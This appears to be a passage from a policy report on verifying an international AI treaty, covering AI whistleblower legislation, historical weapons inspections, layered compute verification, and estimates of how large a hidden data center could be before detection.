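Congress has been considering whistleblower protections for AI workers since May 15, 2025, when Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which went to committee. The bill would protect current and former AI employees who disclose violations of law or failures to respond to substantial dangers, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The Great American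 AI Act includes its own version of these protections. None of these measures was law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026.

California's law on frontier AI already protects some employees, but only if they report a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. According to the Sayidali article, the federal standard of a "substantial and specific" danger is better suited to uncertain risks.

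The federal bill would at best meet part of a treaty's needs. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) recommends that Congress add protection for going public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Congress would probably also need to add explicit protection for reports to an international body, particularly those containing classified information.

### Checks by other states

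Other governments can check some facts without trusting anyone's word. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) compares past security agreements, some of which created institutions to monitor members while others, including the BWC, relied on voluntary compliance.

Inspections would probably have raised serious doubts about Biopreparat within a few years, though its managers would have hidden more from the start. The visits of 1993 and 1994 found evidence of weapons production despite years of Soviet preparation. Earlier, the prospect of chemical inspectors had led Soviet leaders to order their stocks destroyed. But research laboratories would have been harder to judge, and inspectors would have needed to enter the military institutes, which Russia never allowed.

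For AI, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each meant to provide evidence even if others fail. One uses security features inside AI chips to record what the chips do. Another intercepts data passing between chips and compares it with what the owner declared. A third uses sensors such as power meters to estimate how much computing a data center has done. Inspectors then rerun parts of the declared work on secure machines and check whether all the declared work adds up to the estimated total. If it falls well short, the owner has probably left something out. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

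The layers that rely on people could start fairly soon, but Baker's group thinks a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, including a 2025 report on verification by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. That report proposes using inspectors and tamper-proof cameras at declared data centers, and satellites, electricity records, interviews and whistleblowers to find undeclared ones. Seven of the eight would send inspectors on site, but only five would protect whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the proposals focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones, which is the part most likely to fail.

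#### How large could a hidden AI project be?

Researchers measure a computing center in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power. A center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. One automated method for reading satellite images detected all the data centers in its sample above 10 megawatts and none below. A center with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that resembles a hospital's or hotel's, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

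The treaty's limit, which most proposals express as a total number of calculations, affects what such a center could do. The stricter limit in the table, 10^24, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Two other proposals set it at 10^27, a thousand times higher. The detection column follows Koopmanschap and Barten. The times are rough estimates that assume each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, about 40 percent of its rated speed.

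| H100-equivalents | Would outsiders find it? | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Very unlikely from outside | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Difficult | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly yes, if nobody disguises it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide, but possible | 7 hours | 10 months |

A secret center of 1,000 chips could therefore break the stricter limit in about a month, and satellites would have a good chance of missing it. Breaking the looser limit within a year would take close to 100,000 chips, which are much harder to hide. The looser limit would be easier to verify, but it might do less to reduce the danger because it permits far more powerful models. Negotiators will find the choice harder as better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability.

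The institute's draft tries to avoid this by controlling the chips. It would put clusters above 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring and track new chips as factories make them. Tracking is feasible because very few companies can make advanced chips. Finding hidden computing power would then be a problem mainly at the start, when members declare the chips they already have.

That initial count would be difficult. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They use this as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, though nobody is likely to have gathered all the missing chips in one place.

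Sellers can lose track of chips too. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress he had not known that the company's chips were reaching China through a customer called Megaspeed.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea is technically feasible but very demanding, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. Maintenance visits might also give the site away, and underwater microphones could help find it. A data center in a mine or artificial cavern would be easier to maintain, and its builders could pass off the digging as ordinary mining, but it may be easier to detect once it is running.

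These estimates cover whether outsiders would find a site, but not how long it would take. A large training run usually lasts months, so to stop the first forbidden model, inspectors would need to find the site during construction or soon after it started work. Western intelligence services may do better than the published methods, but the figure of 10,000 for satellites comes from a single analysis, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that nobody has studied deliberate concealment thoroughly. They cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

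#### The copy on a classified network

Limits on computing would be less effective against a modified copy of a lawful model. The institute's draft also limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 calculations, but a team could adapt a model for a forbidden military purpose with far fewer. Inspectors could look for the copy only if they were allowed to examine the computers it ran on. Many classified clusters would be large enough to require monitoring under the draft. Governments would probably resist this monitoring more than anything else in the agreement, because they have kept national defense out of the existing European rules.

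Some forbidden research might need little computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including some intended to uncover covert projects, and counts loss of privacy among the drawbacks. Interviewing researchers and watching where they work would reveal more than a satellite could, but would also intrude on many people who had done nothing wrong.

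The main objection to outside verification is that governments may never agree to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes strong political support for cooperation, and the institute concedes that its draft lacks that support so far. Companies would worry about exposing trade secrets, and armies would worry about revealing weaknesses to an enemy.

If governments accepted inspectors, their own treaty officials would also learn more, as Smidovich did when Washington asked him about the Sverdlovsk site. A foreign ministry that had to take inspectors into a classified data center would need staff with the clearance to go in with them.
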